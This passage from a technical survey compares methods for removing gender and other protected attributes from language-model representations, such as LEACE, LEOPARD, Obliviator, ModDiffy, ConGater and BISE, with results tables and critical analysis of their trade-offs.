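Here L is the attacker's loss in predicting the gender s. This resembles adversarial training, but as *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) points out, the method operates on vectors after the encoder has been trained. The user fixes how many directions P removes. Projections of a given size do not form a convex set, which makes the search hard, so R-LACE searches a larger convex set and then converts the result into a true projection. In tests on photographs, removing one direction brought linear attackers within a point of guessing for attributes such as glasses and smiles.

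Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) proposed spectral attribute removal (SAL) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, which finds such directions without training an attacker. SAL calculates the covariance between each number in the representation and the gender label, uses matrix decomposition to find the directions with the largest covariance, and removes them. It needs relatively few examples labeled with gender. With two genders, there is only one such direction, and it is parallel to δ.

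Mean Projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), also removes δ. On word vectors, this one projection hid gender from linear attackers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. But INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

*LEACE* explains why erasing one direction is enough. It proves that representations are linearly guarded, for every convex loss, if and only if their average is the same for women and men. This is equivalent to zero covariance between gender and every number in the representation.

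The proof that equal averages are sufficient relies on the loss being convex, which makes the average loss over a group at least the loss at the group's average score. A linear attacker's loss is therefore at least what it would be if every woman had the women's average representation and every man had the men's. If the two averages are equal, everyone would then get the same score, so the attacker can do no better than a constant predictor. Conversely, if the averages differ, a constant predictor can reduce its cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, by moving its weights slightly in the direction of the difference.

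Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average, and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that covary with gender after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of x − μ that is linearly related to gender. It requires only averages and covariances, so it needs no training.

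For two genders, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − t(x) δ, with t(x) = δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁺δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations and Σ⁺ its (pseudo)inverse. Up to scale, t(x) is the score that linear regression would use to predict gender. In data with equally many women and men, it averages 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men. LEACE moves a text with a score of 0.7 by −0.7δ, and a text with a score of −0.2 by +0.2δ. On average, women move by −0.5δ and men by +0.5δ, which closes the gap of δ between them.

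Mean Projection also moves every text parallel to δ, but it removes the text's whole component in that direction, some of which may come from properties unrelated to gender. LEACE uses the correlations with the other numbers to estimate how much of the component is related to gender, so it moves the texts less on average.

LEACE removes a direction whether or not it is useful for the task. A variant called SPLINCE, which He and colleagues analyse, also equalises the averages but preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label.

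### What linear guarding leaves behind

The guarantee covers convex losses, and accuracy is not one of them. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for every man, +1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Its average is 0 for both men and women, so LEACE would not change it. Yet a rule that labels everyone above 0.5 a woman is right about all the men and 90% of the women. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because the women at −9 would make its loss very large. As He and colleagues note, equal averages also do not stop a linear score from ranking women above men.

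Nonlinear attackers can use differences that linear ones cannot. LEACE shifts text representations along a single direction and leaves most other differences between the groups in place. Women's representations may still be more spread out than men's in some direction, or two numbers in the representation may rise together for women while one rises as the other falls for men. A neural network can also combine evidence about a person's occupation with phrases that indicate gender only within that occupation. INLP removes many more directions, but only ones that a linear classifier found, and the 85.0% on word vectors shows how much gender information can remain.

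This matters whenever the new head is nonlinear, because it can use the same differences. Even a linear head with several outputs can reveal gender through the class it predicts, as Ravfogel and colleagues showed with four to eight classes.

Jourdan and colleagues compared the linear methods on biographies, using four language models (DistilBERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5) that they had first trained to predict occupations. LEACE and R-LACE hid gender very well from logistic regression, but a two-layer neural network could still recover it.

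Like Shen and colleagues' comparison, *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports no clear-cut connection between leakage and the true-positive-rate gap. It also tested BERT after adversarial fine-tuning with either a linear or a nonlinear adversary. Neither adversary reduced the gap or made gender harder for attackers to predict.

### Removing components that predict gender

TaCo, the method that Jourdan and colleagues propose, uses a nonlinear classifier to decide what to remove. It has three steps:

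1. Approximate the representations of all texts by combinations of 20 components. In matrix form, A ≈ UW, where A has one row per text, U contains the amount of each component in each text, and W contains the components themselves.
2. Train a neural network to predict gender from the representations. Vary the amount of one component at a time and measure how much this affects the predictions of gender and of occupation, including its interactions with other components. Statisticians call this measure the total Sobol index.
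3. Rank the components by their importance for gender divided by their importance for occupation. Remove the first k, rebuild the representations from the rest, and train a new head.

Jourdan and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 19 and three ways of finding the components. Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for uncorrelated directions in which the data vary most, gave the best results. With PCA, TaCo made gender much harder for the two-layer network to predict, while occupation accuracy stayed high. It balanced these two goals better than LEACE, R-LACE or deleting gendered words, though LEACE and R-LACE were better against linear attackers.

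The method works well only if gender and occupation lie in different components. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a component can contain both, in which case removing it makes occupation prediction worse, while keeping it leaves gender information in the representation.

They also argue that no attacker, however powerful, can recover the removed information. This is true of the components that TaCo deletes, but the remaining ones may still contain gender information, alone or in combination. PCA makes components uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so TaCo gives no guarantee against nonlinear attackers. The evidence that it resists them comes from tests with one type of neural network.

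The approximation in the first step may also explain some of the effect. It reduces 768 numbers to 20 components (512 to 20 for T5), which probably discards a lot of gender information when the encoder was trained on occupations. The charts start at one removed component, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from the approximation and how much from the ranking.

### Matching whole distributions

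Making entire distributions equal is a stronger condition than making only their averages equal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) aims for this stronger condition with a method called LEOPARD. It looks for a projection that keeps r dimensions of the representation where women's and men's texts have the same distribution.

The method measures the difference between the distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The similarity of two texts is

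k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two women's texts, plus the average between two men's texts, minus twice the average between a woman's and a man's. If gender makes no difference, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With this kind of similarity, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

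LEOPARD writes the projection as UUᵀ, where U has r columns, and trains U to reduce

γ ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD².

The first term keeps the columns perpendicular and of length 1, which makes UUᵀ a projection. Training may leave a small difference between the averages, so the "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first. The main assumption is that gender information lies in a set of directions that a projection can remove without removing too much other information. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to spread out the representations within each gender. All the results below use a frozen BERT-base and the same data split.

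| Method | Occupation accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on gender | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.0% | 99.4% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 58.8% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 56.4% | 0.065 |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions kept | 53.4% | 58.8% | 0.066 |
| Cascaded, 50 kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |
| Cascaded, 150 kept | 65.5% | 55.9% | – |
| Cascaded, 250 kept | 70.1% | – | 0.106 |
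| Cascaded, 350 kept | 72.7% | – | 0.104 |

The gap here is the root mean square of the gaps for individual occupations, which gives large gaps more weight than the average that Prost and colleagues use. The attacker is a neural network. Always guessing "man" would be correct 53.5% of the time on this split.

Hiding gender this thoroughly greatly reduces occupation accuracy. With 50 dimensions, the attacker does little better than guessing, but accuracy falls by 26 points. With 150 dimensions, accuracy falls by 14.5 points and the attacker does only slightly better than with 50. Someone who mainly wants a smaller gap can use 350 dimensions, which reduces the gap by a third and lowers accuracy by about 7 points.

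Ranking the versions by leakage again gives a different order from ranking them by fairness. The version with 10 dimensions leaks more than the cascaded version with 50 but has a smaller gap.

An accuracy close to guessing also does not mean the representation is independent of gender. An attacker guesses "man" unless the probability of "woman" exceeds one half, so it can score near 54% even when it has useful evidence. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured how often classifiers predicted each occupation for women and for men, and added up the absolute differences. The sum was 0.57 without erasure and still 0.29 with 50 dimensions. It would have been close to zero if the representation had contained no information about gender.

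The same sum for people's true occupations is about 0.45, calculated from the counts that Prost and colleagues list (their column headings for women and men are swapped). So the ordinary classifier exaggerated the differences between women's and men's occupations, and the cascaded version with 250 dimensions, at 0.40, slightly understated them. Whether to remove more gender information depends on whether one wants accurate predictions for individuals or equal predictions for both groups.

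### The price of independence

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (March 2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti study how much task accuracy is lost with each further reduction in leakage. Their method, Obliviator, can trace the whole trade-off because it transforms the representation gradually.

It measures dependence by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). SAL uses the covariance between gender and weighted sums of the representation's coordinates, and HSIC also includes smooth nonlinear functions of the representation. HSIC is the sum of the squares of all these covariances, so for suitable families of functions it is zero only if the representation and gender are independent.

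Earlier attempts to extend linear methods, including a kernel version of SAL, first mapped the representations into a space of nonlinear features and then applied linear erasure there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this guards only against attackers that are linear in those particular features. An attacker that applies another nonlinear function to them may still succeed. Obliviator instead requires the transformed representation itself to pass the nonlinear test. No formula gives the solution, so the method alternates between two steps:

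1. Train a small network to transform the representations. Its loss rewards low HSIC with gender and high HSIC with the original representation, with the result of the previous round and, if available, with the occupation labels.
2. Find nonlinear functions of the new representation that correlate strongly with the information to keep and have no covariance with gender. Use their values as the input to the next round.

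The second step brings out useful information that the first step might otherwise remove in the next round. The approach assumes that the dependence on gender is smooth enough to detect from a finite sample, and that this sample represents the population. In tests on race and sentiment in tweets, the trade-off worsened as the researchers made the training sample more skewed.

With frozen BERT representations of the biographies and no occupation labels, Obliviator reduced nonlinear attackers to guessing, while the best earlier method left them 8 points above guessing. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on occupations and used the labels during erasure, the best earlier method left attackers 14 points above guessing. The researchers tried several types of attacker and scored each method against the most successful one, which makes the test stricter than most.

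Fully erasing gender from frozen BERT representations greatly reduced occupation accuracy, especially without occupation labels. Accuracy fell less with the representations of larger language models, and only mildly for DeepSeek-LLM-7B with labels. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss reflects how a given model mixes gender with occupation, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world.

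That is partly right, but some of the accuracy loss is unavoidable on this dataset. According to the counts in Prost and colleagues' paper, 9.4% of the women are nurses, compared with 0.8% of the men. A classifier using a representation fully independent of gender has to predict "nurse" at the same rate for women and men. Across all occupations, about 23% of the women would need a different occupation for the women's distribution to match the men's. Women are 46% of the dataset, so even a classifier that made no other errors would get about 10% of predictions wrong.

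This limits occupation accuracy to about 90%, well above the 80% that a classifier reaches with unmodified BERT representations. Many of the forced errors could fall on people the classifier already gets wrong, so the limit does not explain the drop to 55%. Most of that loss probably comes from the erasure methods or from the way BERT encodes the two properties, so a better method could avoid some of it.

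### Keeping everything except gender

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham published such a method in October 2026, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They argue that Obliviator's way of preserving information is flawed. High HSIC with the original representation does not guarantee that much information survives, because HSIC depends on scale and on the choice of similarity function. For example, shrinking all the numbers in a representation by the same factor changes HSIC but loses no information.

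Their alternative is a conditional autoencoder. An encoder network e turns the representation x into a code z = e(x) of 512 numbers. A decoder network d then receives both the code and the person's gender s, and tries to reconstruct x. Training reduces

‖x − d(e(x), s)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), s),

averaged over the texts in each batch. The first term penalises lost information. Since the decoder is told the gender separately, the code can leave it out without making reconstruction harder. The second term penalises any gender information that remains in the code. After training, the occupation classifier uses only the code.

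This objective has a theoretical justification. Suppose that every representation has the form x = f(u, s), where u contains everything except gender, u is independent of gender, and no two combinations of u and s give the same x. Suppose also that training achieves perfect reconstruction and a code that is fully independent of gender. Then the information that the code contains about the original is

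I(x; z) = H(x | s) − H(x | z, s) = H(x | s) = H(u).

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. H(x | z, s) is zero because the code and the gender together determine x. The code therefore retains everything in u, and no other gender-independent code computed from x can retain more. Simai and colleagues call this perfect nonlinear guardedness. If reconstruction is approximate and small changes in x correspond to small changes in u, the error in recovering u is at most a constant times the reconstruction error.

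The theorem is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests because it assumes that the code is independent of gender, which is what a user needs to establish. Under that assumption, it proves that the code loses no other information. Simai and colleagues state that the result describes an ideal solution, which training is not guaranteed to find.

The assumption that everything else is independent of gender also fails on Bias in Bios, where occupation is part of u and differs between women and men. The researchers tested such violations in a simulation where u was three random numbers and the attribute depended on the first to varying degrees. The attacker stayed at chance throughout. The other two numbers remained almost fully recoverable from the code, but the first gradually disappeared as its link with the attribute grew stronger. This suggests that on the biographies, the method would lose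 information about strongly gendered occupations first.

They compared the methods on frozen representations from four language models. Each row of the table gives occupation accuracies at about the same level of gender leakage.

| Language model | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Conditional autoencoder | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% without occupation labels, 61% with them |
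| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder did better for every model, even though it never used occupation labels. On BERT it kept 18 points more than Obliviator without labels and 13 more than Obliviator with them. Training on BERT was also faster, taking about 9 minutes compared with 25 for 15 rounds of Obliviator.

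The attackers were neural networks with five hidden layers. Simai and colleagues trained each one three times and kept the highest accuracy. Attackers in most earlier studies had one hidden layer of 100 units, which can miss information that a larger network finds. Simai and colleagues also trained five versions of each method and reported the one with the best overall trade-off, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

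Erasure was incomplete on LLaMA, where the attacker still scored 9 points above guessing, so the 81% comes with noticeably more leakage than the other models' results. Even for BERT, an accuracy of 56% does not rule out differences in how often a classifier predicts each occupation for women and men, as LEOPARD's results showed.

### Erasure without gender labels

All of these methods need gender labels for the people in the training data, which organisations often do not record or may not be allowed to use. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the labels with texts in which people describe themselves. Its method, H-SAL, is a variant of SAL, which can use any list of numbers in place of a gender label.

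A language model turns each person's self-description into a vector h. H-SAL then computes the covariance of h with the representation x of the text to be classified, finds the k directions with the largest covariance, and removes them:

x ← (I − UUᵀ) x,

where the columns of U are the k directions. A gender label with two values yields a single direction, while self-descriptions yield many, so the user can choose how much to remove. The method assumes that whatever links the self-description to the text includes the protected attribute. It may also remove harmless information, since a programmer's profile and answers will both mention programming.

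Shao and colleagues tested it on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, not on Bias in Bios. The task was to predict whether users had rated an answer as helpful. They removed 50 directions and kept all of each user's answers in the same data split. To measure fairness, they inferred users' genders by matching display names with a list of baby names. The table shows the true-positive-rate gap between women and men in percentage points, averaged over BERT and two larger language models.

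| Site | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL with gender labels | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Super User | 11.6 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| English | 9.9 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 9.5 |

For gender, the effect is small. On Super User, removing random directions worked almost as well as H-SAL, and on Stack Overflow, H-SAL widened a gap that was close to zero. H-SAL also lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.4 points, and accuracy was only 54% to 59% to begin with, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

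The results for other attributes were much better. On Stack Overflow, H-SAL reduced the gap between users from different countries from 11.5 to 2.0 points, while SAL with country labels reduced it to 3.4. H-SAL also reduced the gap between users with high and low reputation from 8.6 to 0.3. People often mention their location and career in a profile, but they may give fewer clues to their gender. No one has tested whether self-descriptions would work better for biographies, which are full of clues to gender.

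## Masks that are trained to remove gender

Confounder Filtering and its 2025 extensions choose which weights to remove by how much each one changes when the network learns to predict gender. They do not check whether removing those weights hides gender. Other methods train the network to hide it. They measure how much gender information the representation reveals, often with an adversary, and use the result to train a mask, a small set of weight changes or a set of gates. Like weight masking, these methods intervene inside the network, but they share adversarial training's aim of reducing the gender information that the representation reveals.

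### ModDiffy: a removable change to the weights

Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, wanted users to be able to switch gender removal on and off. A model should ignore gender when a text is about nurses or CEOs, but it may need it when the text is about pregnancy. With ordinary adversarial training, this would require a separate copy of the whole model for each attribute.

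Their method, ModDiffy, stores the changes that hide one attribute in a list δ, which has an entry for every weight but is almost entirely zeros. The original classifier uses the weights θ, and the debiased one uses θ + δ. Each entry is the product of a size w and a gate m, so

δ = m ⊙ w.

Training changes m and w to reduce the sum of three losses:

1. The task loss, computed from the changed representation with the original head.
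2. A debiasing loss, which is high when the changed representation reveals the attribute.
3. A sparsity loss, which penalises the number of entries that are not zero.

A slight adjustment to a gate usually leaves the count of nonzero entries unchanged, so using that count as the third loss would give training no direction. ModDiffy instead makes the gates random during training and adds up the probabilities that they are open. With the researchers' settings, this sum is Σⱼ σ(log αⱼ), where αⱼ is a trainable number for gate j and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function. Every gate starts with log αⱼ = 5, a 99.3% chance of being open, and tends to close unless the change it controls helps with the other two losses. For BERT-base, the researchers then keep at most the largest 1% of the changes and train those further.

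They tried two debiasing losses. One uses five adversaries and gradient reversal. The other is the maximum mean discrepancy, the same distance between distributions that LEOPARD uses. They describe this second loss as reducing mutual information.

There are also two training schedules. In the parallel schedule, each batch of texts is used first to train the classifier on its task and then to update δ. The post-hoc schedule starts from a trained classifier and changes only δ, which suits an organisation that already has a model in use.

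Hauzenberger and colleagues tested both versions on three tasks: predicting occupations from Bias in Bios biographies with names and gendered words removed; classifying tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal; and predicting whether a tweet mentions another user. The table shows task accuracy followed by the attacker's accuracy, in percent, for BERT-base with the adversarial loss. The attacker's accuracy is averaged across groups, so guessing gives 50% for gender and dialect and 20% for the five age groups.

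| Task and hidden attribute | Ordinary classifier | Adversarial training of all weights | ModDiffy, post-hoc | ModDiffy, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, gender | 84.1 / 67.2 | 84.2 / 56.9 | 84.5 / 61.6 | 84.2 / 53.7 |
| Hate speech, dialect | 82.0 / 93.0 | 81.9 / 84.5 | 81.3 / 66.0 | 81.2 / 75.4 |
| Mentions, gender | 93.5 / 70.4 | 93.7 / 52.3 | 93.7 / 57.0 | 93.5 / 53.0 |
| Mentions, age | 93.5 / 53.6 | 92.9 / 31.4 | 93.7 / 31.7 | 93.5 / 30.1 |

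Task accuracy never fell by more than 0.8 points. In the biographies, the parallel version reduced gender leakage from 17.2 to 3.7 points, while adversarial training of the whole network reduced it to 6.9. In the tweets, the two methods hid gender about equally well. The distance-based loss worked less well. When the parallel version used it, attackers still predicted gender with 58.8% accuracy in the biographies and 59.3% in the tweets.

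The 53.7% for biographies is lower than the roughly 61% that someone could reach on this measure by knowing only each person's true occupation, even though the representation still identifies the occupation 84% of the time. This is probably because the researchers repeated biographies in the training set until every occupation had equal numbers of women and men. If the attackers were trained on this set too, they would not have learned to associate nurses with women. The figure would then measure the gender information that the representation contains beyond occupation, which is arguably the part that matters.

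The tweet results have a different weakness. The tweets come from the collection that Barrett and colleagues criticised, and the researchers split them at random, so attackers may have partly learned to recognise authors.

Hauzenberger and colleagues also ran INLP, which erases linear directions one at a time. On the biographies, it lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.5%, but occupation accuracy fell to 66.2%. ModDiffy removed slightly less gender information, and its occupation accuracy was 18 points higher. However, ModDiffy had the advantage of being able to train the encoder.

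### How few weights need to change

Hiding gender required changing 0.27% of the weights for the biographies and 0.01% for the tweets, which is roughly 11,000 weights in a model of this size. The 2025 masks for dementia transcripts removed 10% of the weights in their best-known example. A method that can adjust a weight by any amount should need fewer changes than one that can only set weights to zero, but a difference this large also suggests that zeroing removes much information unrelated to gender.

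For the biographies, ModDiffy made most of its changes in the lower layers, where zeroing 15% of the weights had damaged the dementia classifier. It altered 0.56% of the weights in layer 3 and 0.26% in layer 12.

When the researchers repeated the training five times from different random starting points, the runs changed largely different weights. Many small sets of changes can evidently hide gender about equally well, so the location of a successful change is weak evidence of where the network stores gender. Locations inferred from weight updates, as in Confounder Filtering, may also be unreliable, although nobody has run the same repetition test on that method.

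Changes for different attributes can also be added together. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained one δ for gender and another for age, both in parallel with the same classifier, and applied both at once. The attackers reached 52.8% for gender and 30.2% for age, about the same as with each change alone, and task accuracy stayed at 93.5%.

This is a weaker test of combining changes than it seems, because the change for gender alone had already lowered the attacker's accuracy on age from 53.6% to 32.2%. The researchers infer that gender and age are correlated in these tweets. But the post-hoc change for gender lowered accuracy on age only to 45.4% on the same data, so correlation cannot be the whole explanation. Parallel training may also discard a lot of information about writing style that isn't needed to predict mentions.

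### ConGater: gates with adjustable strength

ModDiffy's removal is either on or off. Much the same team then built a version with a dial. Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters*, add a small network, called an adapter, after each layer of the transformer. The adapter leaves the layer's weights alone and scales down its outputs. For a layer output h, it computes

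v = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

and multiplies each number in h by a gate

g = 1 − log₂(ω + 1) / (1 + eᵛ).

The user sets the strength ω from 0 to 1. At ω = 0, every gate is 1 and the classifier behaves as if it had no adapters. At ω = 1, the formula becomes the sigmoid function of v.

For example, suppose one number in h is 3 and the adapter computes v = −2 for it. The number stays at 3 when ω = 0, shrinks to 1.45 when ω = 0.5, and shrinks to 0.36 when ω = 1. If v were 4, the gate would be 0.98 even at ω = 1, so the number would hardly change. Because v depends on h, each text gets its own gates, whereas a weight mask is the same for every text.

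Training alternates between two steps. One sets ω = 0 and updates the classifier for the task. The other sets ω = 1, freezes the classifier, and updates the adapters to reduce the task loss plus an adversarial loss with five adversaries. Training never uses values of ω between 0 and 1. The adapters contain about 7.1 million weights, 6% of the whole model, so they are much larger than ModDiffy's changes.

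The next table uses the same format as the one above, again for BERT-base.

| Task and hidden attribute | Ordinary classifier | Adversarial training of all weights | ConGater, ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, gender | 84.6 / 67.3 | 84.0 / 60.8 | 85.0 / 58.7 |
| Hate speech, dialect | 81.0 / 92.9 | 81.0 / 84.4 | 81.0 / 67.5 |
| Mentions, gender | 93.6 / 69.6 | 92.4 / 59.8 | 93.8 / 55.3 |
| Mentions, age | 93.6 / 42.3 | 92.4 / 31.3 | 93.8 / 21.3 |

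ConGater hid every attribute better than adversarial training of the whole network did, without reducing accuracy, but the results varied somewhat by model. With RoBERTa, whole-network adversarial training hid gender in the tweets better, at 52.0% compared with 55.4% for ConGater. With BERT-Mini, a much smaller model, ConGater lowered occupation accuracy from 82.4% to 81.7%, perhaps because a small network has less capacity to represent gender and occupation separately.

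Comparing the two tables gives only weak evidence that ModDiffy hides gender better, because their results for adversarial training differ. For gender in the tweets, the figure is 52.3% in one paper and 59.8% in the other, although much the same people ran the method on the same data. That difference is larger than most of the differences between methods.

Masoudian and colleagues then trained new attackers at intermediate strengths. The attackers' accuracy fell steadily as ω rose, so adjusting ω works even at settings not used in training. Fairness improved much less, with the differences in true positive rates between groups shrinking only slightly on biographies and hate speech. The researchers agree with Shen and colleagues that hiding an attribute does not necessarily equalise error rates. In the dementia comparison, which used error rates, both ConGater and ModDiffy did worse overall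 than the new weight masks.

Many individual predictions also changed even though average accuracy stayed stable. Increasing ω corrected the label of a female professor whom the original model had classified as a teacher. It also made the model classify a female physician as a nurse, although the original model had classified her correctly. Her biography mentions urgent care and Botox treatments, and it is hard to see why hiding her gender should make the model more likely to classify her as a nurse.

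Removing gender reduced quality more in a search experiment on 215 queries, where the aim was to return results that favour neither gender. The experiment measured quality by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. This fell from 0.234 to 0.168 with ConGater at full strength. A model trained from the start for about the same neutrality scored 0.079, so ConGater lost less than half as much quality.

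Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge the risk that whoever runs the system can turn the dial back to zero. They warn against doing so where fairness has high priority, such as in job recommendations.

### Earlier masks on a frozen BERT

Both of these methods add something to the network, whereas an older line of work only switches parts of it off. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*, froze BERT's weights and trained two masks for its last six layers. One mask was meant to produce a representation of a tweet's toxicity and the other of its author's race.

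They trained the masks on groups of three texts. The first two agree in toxicity but differ in race, and the third shares the first one's race but not its toxicity. For the toxicity mask, the loss is

max(‖z₀ − z₁‖ − ‖z₀ − z₂‖ + 2, 0),

where z₀, z₁ and z₂ are the three representations. It is zero only if the first text is closer to the second than to the third by at least 2, so similarity in race does not help. Another term penalises weights that both masks keep.

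A mask of zeros and ones cannot change in small steps, so Zhang and colleagues stored an ordinary number for each weight and kept the weight if its number exceeded a threshold. They ignored the threshold when computing gradients and adjusted the stored number directly. Later masking methods also use this technique, called a straight-through estimator.

In the training data, 85% of the tweets by Black authors were toxic and 85% of those by white authors were not. The test data had no link between race and toxicity.

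| Model | Toxicity accuracy | Attacker's accuracy on race |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without fine-tuning | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 70.4% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial training | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| Mask on weights | 70.4% | 59.8% |
| Mask on hidden units | 71.4% | 63.5% |

The masks hid race better than adversarial training did and lost no accuracy. The groups of three may partly explain this result. If the first text is a toxic tweet by a Black author, the other two must be a toxic tweet by a white author and a harmless one by a Black author, both rare in the training data. The masks were therefore trained on far more of the rare combinations than the other models were. Zhang and colleagues did not test gender. One of their table captions mentions "gender information leakage", but the attribute in that table is film genre.

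Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, studied gender stereotypes in a general language model rather than the gender of a text's author. They froze BERT-base and trained a mask for blocks of weights in its attention matrices to make the vectors of words like "man" and "woman" perpendicular to those of stereotyped words like "doctor" and "nurse".

Among the models tested, better task performance went with more gender bias. The original model averaged 79.3 on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and had a stereotype score of 62.8, where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences. The masked models whose stereotype scores were within two points of 50 averaged 62 to 67 on GLUE.

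This pattern is probably not a general law, because a model that has lost much of its ability to process English will choose between two sentences almost at random, which also gives a score near 50. Many of the masked models did score close to zero on the GLUE task that tests grammar.

The trade-off was also milder when weights could change. Joniak and Aizawa applied the same debiasing goal to layers 1 to 4 without a mask and got a stereotype score of 53.5 and a GLUE average of 74.7. A masked model with nearly the same stereotype score averaged 65.4 on GLUE. They suggest that the debiasing method may be at fault, and that training for the task and against bias at the same time might help.

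### BISE: finding a less biased network inside a biased one

A method from 2026 does train for both at once. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, asked whether an ordinary biased classifier already contains a smaller network that relies less on the bias. Their method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), leaves every weight fixed and gives each neuron an on-off gate. If hᵢ is the neuron's output and mᵢ a trainable number, the gated output is

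hᵢ if σ(mᵢ/τ) ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The gate is open whenever mᵢ is zero or positive. The temperature τ affects only the gradients, which again come from a straight-through estimator. As τ shrinks, values of mᵢ well away from zero stop receiving gradients, so their gates stop changing. BERT needs 46,848 gates for its 109 million weights, with 3,840 in each of the 12 layers and 768 in the layer that produces the final representation.

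Training the gates reduces

J = L_r(ŷ, y) + γ I(ŝ; s).

The first term is the task error, weighted so that rare combinations of label and bias count more. With two labels and two groups, each example gets a weight of 1/(4p), where p is its combination's share of the data. For the resampled dementia data, this weighting would be the same as ordinary reweighting.

The second term measures how much information about the bias s an auxiliary head can extract from the representation. Here ŝ is the head's prediction, I is mutual information, and γ is 1 in the experiments. The head plays the same role as an adversary, but minimizing mutual information, unlike reversing the gradient, does not push the gates toward making the head consistently wrong.

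The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set every mᵢ to 0, so that all gates are open, and set τ to 1.
2. Attach the auxiliary head to the encoder's output and train it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) to predict the bias.
3. For each batch, update the gates to reduce J, and update the auxiliary head to predict the bias better.
4. After every 10 epochs, halve τ and train the auxiliary head for another 50 epochs.
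5. Stop when τ falls below 0.001, and remove every neuron whose gate is closed.

Ten halvings bring τ below 0.001, so the gates train for 100 epochs, compared with 10 for the BERT classifier. BISE is therefore not quick with these settings, even though it updates very few numbers. The extra training of the auxiliary head seems unnecessary, since 1 epoch worked almost as well as 50 in a test on images.

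De Moura Matos and colleagues justify the second term by pointing out that a perfect auxiliary head extracts at least as much information about the bias as the task head's predictions can contain. They acknowledge that the head may not be perfect. The argument no longer applies once the gates succeed, because the auxiliary head then makes mistakes. The auxiliary head is also a single linear layer, so a nonlinear attacker might find information that it misses.

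Tasks like dementia detection pose a further problem. The label itself reveals something about the bias, and the researchers try to avoid penalising this by computing the information only over examples that go against the usual pattern. This works well with ten digits and ten background colours, because an unusual "3" can have any of nine colours. But it backfires when there are only two labels and two genders. If most of the women in the data are ill and most of the men are healthy, the exceptions are healthy women and ill men, and among them the diagnosis completely determines gender. For a yes-or-no classifier, it would be better to compute the information over all examples, with the same group weights as the task error.

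### The CivilComments result

The text experiment used BERT to recognise toxic comments in CivilComments, a collection of comments from online forums. The bias was whether a comment mentions any of eight sensitive attributes, including male and female. The experiment therefore tests how the classifier treats comments about people and does not involve the commenter's gender.

The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of four groups of comments. The groups are defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it contains such a mention.

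| Classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 59.6% |
| BISE, gates from the end of training | 67.9% |
| BISE, best gates on validation data | 80.4% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 81.0% |

Closing 26% of the gated neurons raised accuracy for the worst group by almost 21 points without changing any weights. This matches the best earlier result in the researchers' comparison, which came from Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group.

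However, 12.5 of the 21 points come from choosing the best gates with validation data. Without that choice, BISE did worse than the 72.0% the paper quotes for reweighting the groups during ordinary training. An organisation would need validation data labelled for the sensitive mentions, with enough examples in the smallest group to make the choice reliable. The paper also gives no average accuracy for this dataset, so the improvement may have lowered accuracy for the other groups.

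### Reweighting does most of the work

To find out which part of the loss matters, De Moura Matos and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which 99% of the examples of each digit had the same background colour. They tested on images where colour and digit were unrelated.

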